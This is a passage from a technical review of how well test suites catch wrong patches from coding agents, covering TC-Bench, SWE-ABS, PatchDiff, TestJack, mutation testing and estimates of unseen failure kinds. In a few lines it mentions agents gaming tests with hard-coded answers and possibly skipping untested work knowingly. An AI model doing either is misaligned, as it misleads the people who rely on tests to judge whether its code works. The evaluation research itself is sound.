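The nearest later check of these findings did not run SAGA itself, but it did test the measure. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, argue that a detection rate over all wrong submissions is inflated because most of them repeat a few easy errors. They propose counting error patterns with a table that has a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test, with a 1 where the program fails:

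| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of independent patterns is the table's rank, the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Programs 2 and 3 fail the same tests, so the rank is 3. The rank is also an upper limit on the number of tests needed to reject every program in the table. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so a program that passes tests 1, 2 and 4 must also pass test 3, and those three tests are enough to reject all four programs. Fewer tests can be enough, and here tests 3 and 4 alone would also reject all four.

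The team first removed wrong programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. For each problem, they then kept a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, choosing programs that shared as few failed tests as possible. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, covers 877 problems with 9,347 wrong programs, less than 2% of the original submissions.

The share of wrong programs that tests caught depended heavily on which programs were chosen. On 100 problems, tests generated in the style of LiveCodeBench caught nearly 100% of all wrong submissions but just over 50% of the selected ones. A random sample of 20 submissions per problem gave almost the same inflated result as the full set. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the best combination of model and method caught 63% of TC-Bench's programs.

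TC-Bench gives a rare error as much weight as a common one, so that 63% does not mean that 37% of wrong programs pass the tests in practice. Estimating how often a benchmark wrongly accepts an agent's patches requires that agent's mistakes in their natural proportions, though a more varied set is better for finding gaps in a suite. Rank counts patterns of failed tests, which only approximate the causes, so two unrelated bugs that break the same tests count as one. A fault that the official tests never trigger does not appear in the table.

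### Whose mistakes should the tests target?

Ma and colleagues also plotted wrong programs written by models and people according to each program's pattern of errors. The models' programs formed a tight cluster, while the human programs were widely spread. Test suites made mostly from model output missed human errors much more often than model errors. The researchers conclude that such suites have the same blind spots as the models, and that test writers should draw on human mistakes.

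A benchmark that grades only models doesn't need to catch mistakes that only people make. TCGBench's detection rates are slightly less relevant to such a benchmark, because all its wrong submissions came from people. A suite that catches 90% of them could do better or worse on agents' patches. It would be more relevant to measure how many wrong patches from agents a suite catches, as *SWEPatchTest* does with 54,830 of them.

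Despite this clustering, model-written tests may still miss what models get wrong. Ma and colleagues took model solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, where 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed. Models also did much better on tests they had written themselves than on official tests for the same problems. A model that misreads a problem can write the same misreading into both the program and the test.

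The cluster may also be less stable than it looks. The experiments used a few models from 2024 and 2025, set to always choose the most likely next word, which reduces variety. As models improve, their common mistakes change, and people also make some of those that remain, such as the geometry error in the missile-interceptor experiment.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that existed in 20 repositories at the start of 2025 and were fixed by the maintainers over the next 18 months. It then asked agents based on ten models to find bugs in the old code. The best configuration found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but of different kinds. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete input handling, such as a missing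 branch for a supported kind of input, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes.

An agent that writes tests for another agent's patch may therefore check the arithmetic but overlook an unhandled variant of the input, the sort of mistake made with the reserved tags in NodeBB. This evidence is indirect, because *PROBE* measures which bugs agents find in existing code, not which bugs they introduce. It is still a reason to score a suite on agents' mistakes and to use human mistakes as an extra source of ideas for new tests.

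### The cost of rejecting more patches

A suite that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and perfect verifier accuracy. Suites for contest problems mostly avoid this because a correct program supplies the expected outputs and most problems have only one right answer. Tests for open-ended tasks lack these safeguards. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates programs that models write to judge agents' work, found some that rejected every case they were given. In *Veritas* (2026), the programs one system wrote for Terminal-Bench tasks rejected 97% of submissions that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

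*SWEPatchTest* shows the trade-off between rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones. Suites written by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest share of any model, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Those written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74.1% and accepted 76.5%. At these rates, if an agent produced 60 correct and 40 wrong patches, GPT-5.6-sol's suites would pass about 30 correct patches and at most 5 wrong ones, and Claude Opus 4.8's would pass about 46 and at most 10. A team that merges patches automatically might prefer the stricter suites, but as a benchmark they would put the agent's success rate near 35% instead of the true 60%.

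Both rates depend on how the patches were labelled correct or wrong. In *SWEPatchTest*, the labels came from the official tests. One task concerns the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but a generated test did not, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the error. If the official tests have accepted a faulty patch, a better suite loses points for rejecting it. Mislabelled programs are common elsewhere too. *CodeHacker* (2026) found about 6,000 submissions in a contest dataset that the original tests had judged incorrectly.

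Problems like these led Wu and colleagues to propose a five-part evidence profile in November 2026, after auditing 33 studies of patch correctness. The last column applies it to SAGA's contest tests:

| Part of the profile | What to record | SAGA's contest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, from what material, and whether the solver saw them or their results | A model, from the problem text and human submissions |
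| Behavioural scope | Which requirements and inputs the tests sample | Boundary cases, and inputs that separate failed from corrected programs |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where expected results come from, and what they share with the solution | A known correct program |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, skipped tests, errors, timeouts and repeated runs | Treatment of timeouts matters, since some submissions are wrong only because they are slow |
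| Label adjudication | Who judged each solution right or wrong, and which cases stayed in dispute | The contest site's verdict |

The profile describes a test suite rather than scoring it, so a strong entry in one row does not make up for a weak one in another. Wu and colleagues have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the profile the same way.

They also recommend reporting four results together: wrong patches caught, correct patches kept, unresolved cases and cost. Unresolved cases can greatly change the results. In one audit they reconstruct, researchers inspected 77 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but behaved differently from the reference. The researchers judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about 51. The share judged wrong is 29% with the undecided patches included and 85% without them.

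Another case shows that a filter's detection rate alone does not reveal whether it loses correct patches or makes them easier to find. In its first evaluation, a filter called PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. In a later evaluation across ten repair tools, the number of cases in which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct fell from 176 without the filter to 127 with it. A newer filter, PRISM, raised that number to 185 and reduced the number of patches someone had to inspect before finding a correct one from 609 to 537.

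### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

All these measures use wrong programs that someone has already found. Statisticians have methods for estimating what a sample leaves out, many of them developed to count animal species. The simplest, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next observation is a new kind at roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 80 of 1,000 failures are each the only one of their kind, the next failure has about an 8% chance of being a new kind.

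*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that this estimate, when based on 1,000 independent observations, is within about 16 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The error is usually smaller, but small catalogues of failures can't support precise figures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to include situations with too few examples in a dataset to rely on, as well as those missing entirely.

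*STADS* (2018) brought species estimation to software testing, treating each new behaviour that generated inputs trigger as a species. One of its tools is Chao's lower bound on the total number of kinds. In a large sample, the number of unseen kinds is at least about *a*²/(2*b*), where *a* kinds have appeared once and *b* twice. If 40 kinds have appeared once and 20 twice, there are probably at least 40 more that haven't been seen.

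This is hard to apply to agents because testers must decide what counts as a kind of failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted the same 961 agent failures in two ways. With eight broad categories, the Good–Turing estimate of unseen kinds is below 1%. With finer groups, the 264 failures in the "incomplete" category belong to 163 groups. At least 62 of these groups must contain exactly one failure from the category, so the estimate for that category is at least 23%. Both figures are valid, but testers can use the finer groups more easily because "incomplete work" does not suggest a particular test.

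The same problem affects a proposed law for how quickly new failure types are found. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) assumes that within a fixed area of use, the number of known failure types grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures examined. If so, a catalogue soon includes nearly all the types it ever will. At the rate the paper uses for planning, finding five more types requires examining about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many.

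Arbuzov and colleagues took the rate from published catalogues with about 8 to 20 categories, a number that was partly the choice of the researchers who compiled them. At that rate, 1,244 failures would fall into about 13 types, but *ProbeAgent* described 536 types in a collection of that size, though across many different environments. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption still needs to be tested. The test would involve counting the types found in increasingly large samples from one area of use.

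Capture–recapture estimates the total number of faults from the overlap between two searches. If two independent methods find *a* and *b* faults and share *m* of them, the total is about *ab*/*m*. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified that Wu and colleagues reconstruct, running all the developers' tests flagged 68 of 877 accepted patches, comparison with the reference flagged 260, and both flagged 45. The formula gives about 393 suspicious patches, 110 more than the 283 that at least one method flagged. This is only an illustration, since many of the differences from the reference may be harmless.

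The method also requires independent searches. If both tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how badly this can distort estimates, using incomplete logs of agents' actions. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. But in a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the remaining record could not capture, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The interval was hardly any wider than before, so nothing in the result indicated the error.

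The same danger applies to test suites, because different models' tests often miss the same kinds of mistake. Paina and colleagues found that, within the same type of bug, repeated searches by one model shared a median of 6.3 times more findings with each other than with the maintainers' fixes. Two searches by similar models would therefore make the list of faults look nearly complete when it is not. Pairing a model's search with engineers' reading or users' bug reports should give a better estimate, though these methods may all be biased toward faults that are easy to notice.

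## Strengthening tests before any solution is seen

Measures such as the detection rate require a collection of wrong programs, which a new task doesn't have. A tester who has the reference solution can still strengthen the tests by working out how a plausible wrong solution would behave differently from it.

### From short functions to whole repositories

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) strengthened the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. Their tool, EvalPlus, prompted ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per function. It then generated up to 1,000 more by altering those inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A correct solution supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per function rose from about 10 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

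One HumanEval function should return the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It still passed the original tests, because they expected answers such as `[2, 3, 4]`, and Python happens to return a set of those numbers in order. EvalPlus exposed the fault with two lists containing 6, 8 and 1.

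*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined SWE-bench, a benchmark built from code repositories. The researchers read 251 passing patches by one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, and compared them with the developers' patches, which is slow work. They judged that 78 (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak: 37 were incomplete, 32 were incorrect and 9 changed the wrong files or functions.

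*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated part of the work. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide where in the repository to add tests and to write them. Two of the researchers then reviewed every case where a patch that had passed the original tests gave different results from the reference patch. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs. When the new test removed them from only one, an agent's patch raised an error.

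UTBoost found 345 wrongly accepted patches in two subsets of SWE-bench, but only 262 of them through its new tests. It found the other 83 by repairing the program that reads test results from the log. That program had misread the names of some tests whose output ran over two lines.

### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

UTBoost's tests came from a general request for more tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added two ways of finding gaps: looking for related code that the tests never run, and writing wrong patches that the tests accept. Their pipeline, published in March 2026, uses GPT-5 and works through each task as follows:

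1. **Draft tests.** The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developer's tests, and writes new tests for as many edge cases as it can. The reference patch must pass them all.
2. **Remove dependence on the reference patch.** The model reviews its tests for details that the issue does not require, such as the order of results. In one task, it replaced a test for the full text of an error message with a test for a few key words and the relevant column names.
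3. **Find the related code.** A technique called program slicing traces which lines supply values to the changed lines or depend on them. To keep this manageable, SWE-ABS looks only within the function or class that the patch changes.
4. **Cover that code.** If the tests leave any of these lines unrun, the model writes tests that reach them.
5. **Write wrong patches.** The model writes up to two mutants of the reference patch. Each should concern the issue and behave incorrectly, yet pass the developer's tests.
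6. **Filter the mutants.** Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves exactly like the reference patch. The pipeline discards irrelevant mutants.
7. **Correct the tests.** If a mutant that behaves differently passes all the tests so far, the model adds a test that rejects it. If a mutant that behaves the same fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

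One mutant produced this way comes from a task in the astronomy library Astropy, whose file reader was supposed to accept "NO", which marks a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the tests covered only the first two. An agent made much the same mistake with the reserved tags in NodeBB.

### The Django password

SWE-ABS's main example comes from the web framework Django. The issue asked for a simpler way of starting PostgreSQL's command-line program, with the database password passed in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. When Python starts another program, the values of its environment variables must be strings. The developer's patch therefore converts the password, but many agents' patches do not:

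```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # reference patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # agent's patch
```

The original test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already a string, so `str()` leaves it unchanged and both versions pass. The strengthened test uses the number 123456 and expects the string `'123456'`. The agent's version fails because it stores a number. Of the patches that passed the original tests, 25 made this mistake.

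A mutant that drops `str()` passes the original test, which reveals the gap. Measuring coverage could not have revealed it, because the test already runs the faulty line.

The 25 patches may not all deserve to fail. The issue does not mention passwords that are not strings, and converting the password to a string matters only if someone enters it in Django's settings as a number. SWE-ABS treats the conversion as part of the requirement because the reference patch contains it. A maintainer might instead consider it a useful safeguard beyond what the issue requires.

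### What the stronger tests rejected

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests, and 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%) had at least one patch that failed. *SWE-Proof*, which looked for mistakes in each passing patch separately, found a failing test for 26.8% of patches, though for different agents.

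The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The new leader scored 65.4%. All 30 agents changed rank. Many of their original scores were less than a point apart, so even small differences in how often their patches failed could reorder them.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, in 10 tasks. SWE-ABS's method may not deserve all the credit for the difference, because UTBoost used GPT-4o and SWE-ABS used the much stronger GPT-5. To separate the stages of SWE-ABS, the team measured the tests after each one:

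| Tests | Tasks in which a passing patch fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests from mutants as well | 251 | 14.56 points |

The first drafts account for 71% of the fall, so most of the improvement came from asking a strong model for edge cases while showing it the correct answer. Tests for uncovered lines added little, which would make sense if most of the remaining mistakes are in code that the tests already run. Mutants added 3.26 points, or about 490 rejected patches. Some of that gain may come from giving the model more attempts at writing tests, since the team did not compare mutants with an equal number of extra requests for edge cases.

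The method also worked on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several programming languages. In 97 of 150 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. At least one agent had solved each of the 150 tasks, so the share of affected tasks is probably higher than it would be on the whole benchmark. Still, the benchmark evidently had weak tests, even though the best agent scored only 45.89%. A low score shows that the tasks are hard for agents, but the tests can still miss subtle mistakes.

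Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. They found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 type mismatches, 6 missed boundaries, 1 off-by-one error and 4 others. Few catalogues cover mistakes that passed the original tests, and this one includes only those that the new tests could catch. It contains few boundary mistakes, whereas out-of-bounds access caused many of the crashes in *Unreliable in Practice?*. Agents can run their code, so they probably notice and fix many crashes before they submit.

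One logic error concerned the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a record, so it should appear for users who have permission to add records. The old code required permission to change them, and the agent's patch required both permissions. None of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them. Testing each permission without the other is useful for an agent that tends to add a condition where it should replace one.

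### Are the rejected patches really wrong?

The 19.78% is an estimate of false acceptances only if the new tests are fair. To check the models' votes, the team labelled 100 random mutants by hand as behaving differently from the reference patch or not. The votes matched 98% of the human labels.

That check supports the labels, but the harder problem is that the strengthened tests may reject correct solutions. SWE-ABS treats a mutant as wrong if it is relevant to the issue and behaves differently from the reference patch. If the issue leaves some behaviour open, a correct alternative also behaves differently, and the pipeline may then write a test that rejects it. The voting instructions offer some protection, since they tell the models to discard a mutant that changes a setting whose value the issue does not specify. The loosening step offers less because it relies on mutants that behave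 exactly like the reference patch, and these mutants will pass almost any test that checks only behaviour.

The researchers therefore inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, they found tests that required incidental details of the reference patch. One task was to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displayed certain values. The developer's fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required this limit, which the issue did not mention. A correct fix that used pytest's default limit of 240 could fail that test.

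The team corrected these tests by hand before calculating the main results. If every patch for the 53 tasks is counted as correct instead, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, 15.2% of those that had passed. This figure is more conservative, but it still depends on the team's judgement of which tests were too strict.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. SWE-ABS spent about $2.50 per task on the model, or $1,250 for the benchmark's 500 tasks, and anyone can reuse the resulting tests on later agents. Inspecting 500 sets of tests by hand probably costs more.

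### Mutants designed to slip past existing tests

SWE-ABS gives the model a repository and lets it run the tests repeatedly until its mutant passes. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (September 2026), Kiele, Saad and colleagues asked whether a model could find a gap in a single attempt, just by reading the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They gave the model each problem with a correct solution and the original tests, and asked it for one subtle bug that those tests would miss.

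A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the original tests but failed at least one of the extra tests from EvalPlus. These results are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models, and for the rule-based tool mutmut:

| Method | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the original tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model does not see them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based edits | 4.4% | 5.7% |

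The percentages are shares of all mutants each method generated. Seeing the original tests let the model look for untried inputs, instead of mostly writing bugs that those tests already caught. The benefit depended on the model. GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest on HumanEval, reached only 31.7% there with the tests in view.

Feedback from running the tests could partly replace reading them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had up to three attempts and received the test results from each, its success rate on HumanEval rose to 83.5% without the tests in the prompt and 98.2% with them.

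Each successful mutant gives a test writer a concrete example of a mistake that the suite would accept. Some also exposed gaps that remained in the EvalPlus tests after hundreds of automatically varied inputs had been added. Gemini's mutants passed those tests on 65 problems, and one of the researchers checked these cases by hand. Nine behaved correctly and seven exploited an unclear problem statement, but 49 contained real faults. For example, one problem is to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, and none of the tests used an empty piece of text.

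Success rates on repositories may be lower. The original suites averaged fewer than ten tests per problem for HumanEval and three for MBPP, which left many gaps to find. Each problem also concerns a single self-contained function. Outside a benchmark like this, there is no second suite to confirm that a surviving mutant is wrong, so someone has to decide from the requirement, with the same difficulties as in SWE-ABS.

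### Do mutants resemble the mistakes agents make?

A test written for an invented mistake is useful only if it also catches mistakes that agents make. The most direct evidence that it can comes from SWE-ABS, whose mutant stage led to the rejection of about 490 agent-submitted patches that the earlier tests had accepted. The model that wrote the mutants did not need to see those patches. This does not show that the mutants were realistic, however, because a test aimed at one mistake can also catch a different one.

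In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured realism more closely, using 1,991 real bugs in Java programs. Their method, SMART, searches 130,000 past bug fixes for code similar to the code under test and shows the matches to a model as examples. It also trains the model on mutants that behaved like real bugs. In one case, the search found a bug where a programmer had confused rows with columns, and the model wrote a mutant that counted a table's columns instead of its rows. Rules that swap operators or change constants are unlikely to produce this mistake.

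SMART had a real-bug detection rate of 92.61%, a measure of how often the tests that expose a real bug also detect mutants of the same code. An earlier model-based method, LLMut, reached 57.86%. However, individual mutants often behaved quite differently from the bug. To measure this, the team compared the tests that each one fails:

similarity = shared failing tests / √(tests the mutant fails × tests the bug fails)

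If a mutant fails four tests and a bug fails only one, which is among those four, the similarity is 1/√4, or 0.5. Two faults that fail exactly the same tests score 1. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for LLMut. A typical mutant is therefore a poor copy of a particular real bug. This is partly unavoidable, since a function can go wrong in many ways and each mutant is compared with only one bug.

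None of these bugs came from coding agents. Liu and colleagues provide an older comparison that does use models' mistakes. They looked for small selections of the EvalPlus tests that would do the work of the full set, and chose them in different ways. GPT-4's score under each selection shows how many of its mistakes the tests caught:

| Tests | Average number per function | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
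| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| With tests chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| With tests chosen to kill mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| With tests chosen to reject other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All tests | about 764 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen for catching other models' mistakes caught the most mistakes by GPT-4, whose own programs were not used in the selection. The same was true for 17 of the other 18 models compared, and the remaining one scored the same under every selection. Part of the advantage comes from this selection having two or three more tests per function. The result shows that tests can kill every mutant of a given kind and still miss many of a model's real mistakes. The mutants were simple rule-based ones, such as a changed comparison sign, so model-written mutants might do better.

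Mutants are also likely to differ from agents' mistakes because a mutant usually starts as a correct solution and is then slightly damaged. *Test vs Mutant* (2026), which pits a model that writes mutants against one that writes tests, limits its mutants to single-line changes, partly to avoid code that won't compile. An agent starts from the unrepaired code and may choose the wrong approach altogether, as in the Matplotlib task where the agent changed four display files instead of the saved value.

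Agents also leave work unfinished in several places. In one of the rejected SWE-ABS patches, for the algebra library SymPy, the agent had to make operations on a customised type of object return that same type. It changed part of the main constructor but not the other methods that create such objects. A mutant generator could reproduce this mistake by undoing parts of the reference patch, but only if it undoes several lines together.

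A model is also limited to mutants that it can identify as wrong. Agents often make mistakes because they misunderstand the existing code, and a model with the same misunderstanding is unlikely to write a mutant based on it. Giving the model the reference patch helps because it shows the correct behaviour, but the model may still fail to predict which wrong alternatives an agent is likely to choose.

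None of these studies compares mutants with agents' wrong patches for the same tasks, though the similarity measure would allow it. Until someone does, mutants are better for suggesting tests than for estimating how many wrong patches a suite would accept. SMART's results suggest that showing the model any past patches in which agents made similar mistakes could make mutants more realistic. TestJack instead waits for an agent's patch and writes tests for it.

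## Writing new tests for each submitted solution

Once an agent has submitted a patch, a tester can run it and the reference patch on the same inputs and look for different results, rather than guess which mistakes it might contain. This technique is called differential testing. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, automated it with a tool called PatchDiff. They applied the tool to 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, produced by three agents. Wu and colleagues reconstruct this audit.

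### When a difference is a defect

PatchDiff handles each patch in four steps:

1. It runs the repository's tests and records which functions call which. This identifies functions that the tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either patch.
2. It chooses up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the changed code.
3. It gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the related code. The model writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
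4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test that passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the patches (29.6%). Some of these differences may be noise because, as Wu and colleagues note, the last step requires a test to pass consistently on one patch but fail at least once on the other. A test that fails at random in 5% of runs, regardless of the patch, would meet this requirement almost half the time.

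One clear defect was in an agent's patch for the algebra library SymPy, which has a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated. In this mode, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error about imaginary ones. The library checked each coordinate's imaginary part, and Python treated the unevaluated result as true even when its value was zero. The developer corrected the check, but the agent turned it off in this mode. Both patches fix the reported problem. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, and only the developer's patch raises the error.

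It is often unclear whether a difference matters, so the team confirmed only 22 of the 77 patches it inspected (28.6%) as incorrect and left 51 undecided. Half of the 22 met the request in the issue but broke something else. One undecided patch was for Matplotlib, which crashed when saving certain figures because it could not store an object called the canvas. The agent's patch drops the canvas, so it is empty when the figure is loaded again, while the reference patch keeps it available. The issue does not specify which should happen.

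If the 77 patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the repository's wider tests without showing a difference in PatchDiff, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of the 877. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as incorrect would raise it to about 31%.

### Witness tests

PatchDiff leaves people to decide which differences are defects. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, automated that decision as well. Their system, TestJack, published in October, distinguishes three sets of behaviour:

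- **Tested behaviour** is what the benchmark's tests check.
- **Required behaviour** is what the task description states or implies.
- **Reference behaviour** is everything the reference patch does, including incidental choices such as the wording of an error message.

TestJack assumes that the benchmark's tests check only required behaviour, and that the reference solution does everything required. A patch that passes the tests can then be defective only in behaviour that is required but untested. Differential testing compares the patch's behaviour with the reference solution's, so on its own it also finds differences in incidental choices, which are not defects. Writing tests from the description alone avoids this problem, but a model may misinterpret the description and write tests that require the wrong result.

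TestJack therefore uses the description to decide what to test and the reference patch to check the expected result. It refutes a patch if it finds a witness test, which must meet three conditions:

1. The test checks a requirement of the task description.
2. It passes on the reference patch.
3. It fails on the agent's patch.

An example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. One task was to let programs in a small language assign values to part of an array, moving through it in steps. A step of -1 goes backwards, so `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the array. The agent's patch copies the items one by one into the same array that it is reading from. With `[1, 2, 3]`, this happens:

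| Copy | Array afterwards |
|---|---|
| Item at position 0 to position 2 | `[1, 2, 1]` |
| Item at position 1 to position 1 | `[1, 2, 1]` |
| Item at position 2, now 1, to position 0 | `[1, 2, 1]` |

When `a` is `[1, 2, 3]`, the assignment `a[::-1] = a` should produce `[3, 2, 1]`, but the patch overwrites the 3 before reading it. The official tests run this code but assign only from separate arrays, as in `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`, so nothing gets overwritten too early. A witness test can run the first assignment and check that the result is `[3, 2, 1]`. An array such as `[1, 2, 1]` would hide the fault because it is the same in both directions.

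### The audit and the reviewer

To search for witness tests, an agent based on GPT-5.5 audits each accepted patch in five steps:

1. **Set up three copies of the repository.** One has the agent's patch, one has the reference patch and one has neither. Benchmark tests that pass on the unpatched copy cannot show that the agent fixed anything.
2. **List the requirements.** The auditor splits the task description into separate requirements. For each, it records whether the benchmark's tests check it and whether the patch implements it.
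3. **Look for likely faults.** The auditor examines code in the patch that the tests never run, signs of gaming such as hard-coded answers, and other possible defects. Mutants help it find behaviour that the tests do not check.
4. **Write tests.** For each suspected fault, the auditor writes a test that must fail on the agent's patch and pass on the reference patch.
5. **Report.** The auditor gives a verdict and explains each fault, its cause, the requirement it violates and why the benchmark's tests missed it.

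A second agent, the reviewer, then labels each test valid, questionable or invalid, and only a valid test can refute a patch. The reviewer is instructed to treat the task description as the only authority on what the program should do, so it may not consider behaviour required just because the reference patch has it. It must also reject tests that depend on details such as exact error messages, unless the description or the project's established public behaviour requires them.

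One refuted patch was for the music server Navidrome. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, and the description asked for a new database column to store them. The agent added the field to the program but never created the column. The official evaluation ran a single test, which checked that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg`. TestJack's witness test sets up a temporary database with the program's own code and checks that the column exists. Some of the repository's existing tests also failed because the column was missing, but the benchmark does not run them.

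TestJack always enforces requirements that the task description states. Requirements that the description only implies are harder to judge, so TestJack checks how other models handled them. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its accepted patches for the task fail the test. If more than half of the models skip an implied requirement, TestJack attributes the failures to the description and does not refute the patches.

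A DeepSWE task for Textual, a library for text-based interfaces, shows why such a rule is useful. The task was to add a flag showing whether a log display is following its newest entries. The description did not specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off, and there were two reasonable readings. The reference patch sets it to false in that case, but all 30 accepted patches set it to true if the display was already at the end.

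However, the rule can excuse the mistakes that agents typically make. If most models overlook the same implied requirement, TestJack treats it as impossible to infer. For example, if most models had matched NodeBB's reserved tags case-sensitively, the rule could have excused the mistake, even though the existing code shows that case should not matter. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a misreading or knowingly skip untested work.

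### Results on five benchmarks

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 accepted trials by recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models. In this table, the score is the share of all trials that count as solved:

| Benchmark | Accepted trials | Refuted | Share refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
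| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted trials. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon result comes from only two tasks.

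DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its makers wrote the tests by hand to accept any correct implementation. Its detailed task descriptions may partly explain the rate, since they contain more requirements for agents to overlook and auditors to enforce. All the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro trials also came from GPT-5.6-sol, while DeepSWE's came from several models, so differences between the benchmarks' rates do not reflect test quality alone.

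### Sharing tests between patches

A full audit of one trial cost about $9, judging by the savings that Yao and colleagues report for a cheaper version. The cheaper version relies on different patches for the same task having the same faults:

1. Before examining any patch, an agent writes tests for requirements that the official tests neglect. TestJack keeps those that pass on the reference patch and refutes every trial that fails one.
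2. TestJack picks one of the remaining trials at random and audits it in full.
3. If the audit produces witness tests, TestJack runs them on all the remaining trials and refutes those that fail. If it finds none, TestJack sets the audited trial aside as clean.
4. TestJack repeats the last two steps until no trials remain or it reaches its limit, which was three audits per task in the experiments.

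One DeepSWE task asked agents to add a new cookie store to httpx, a Python library for web requests, and 42 trials passed the official tests. Other tests, written in advance, found mistakes in 11 of them. Three audits then produced four witness tests, which found mistakes in 13 more.

One of the audited patches lost a cookie's "Secure" mark when importing it from an older store, so the library would send the cookie over an unencrypted connection. The official tests missed this because they covered the two features separately, importing only ordinary cookies and checking Secure cookies only when they came from a website.

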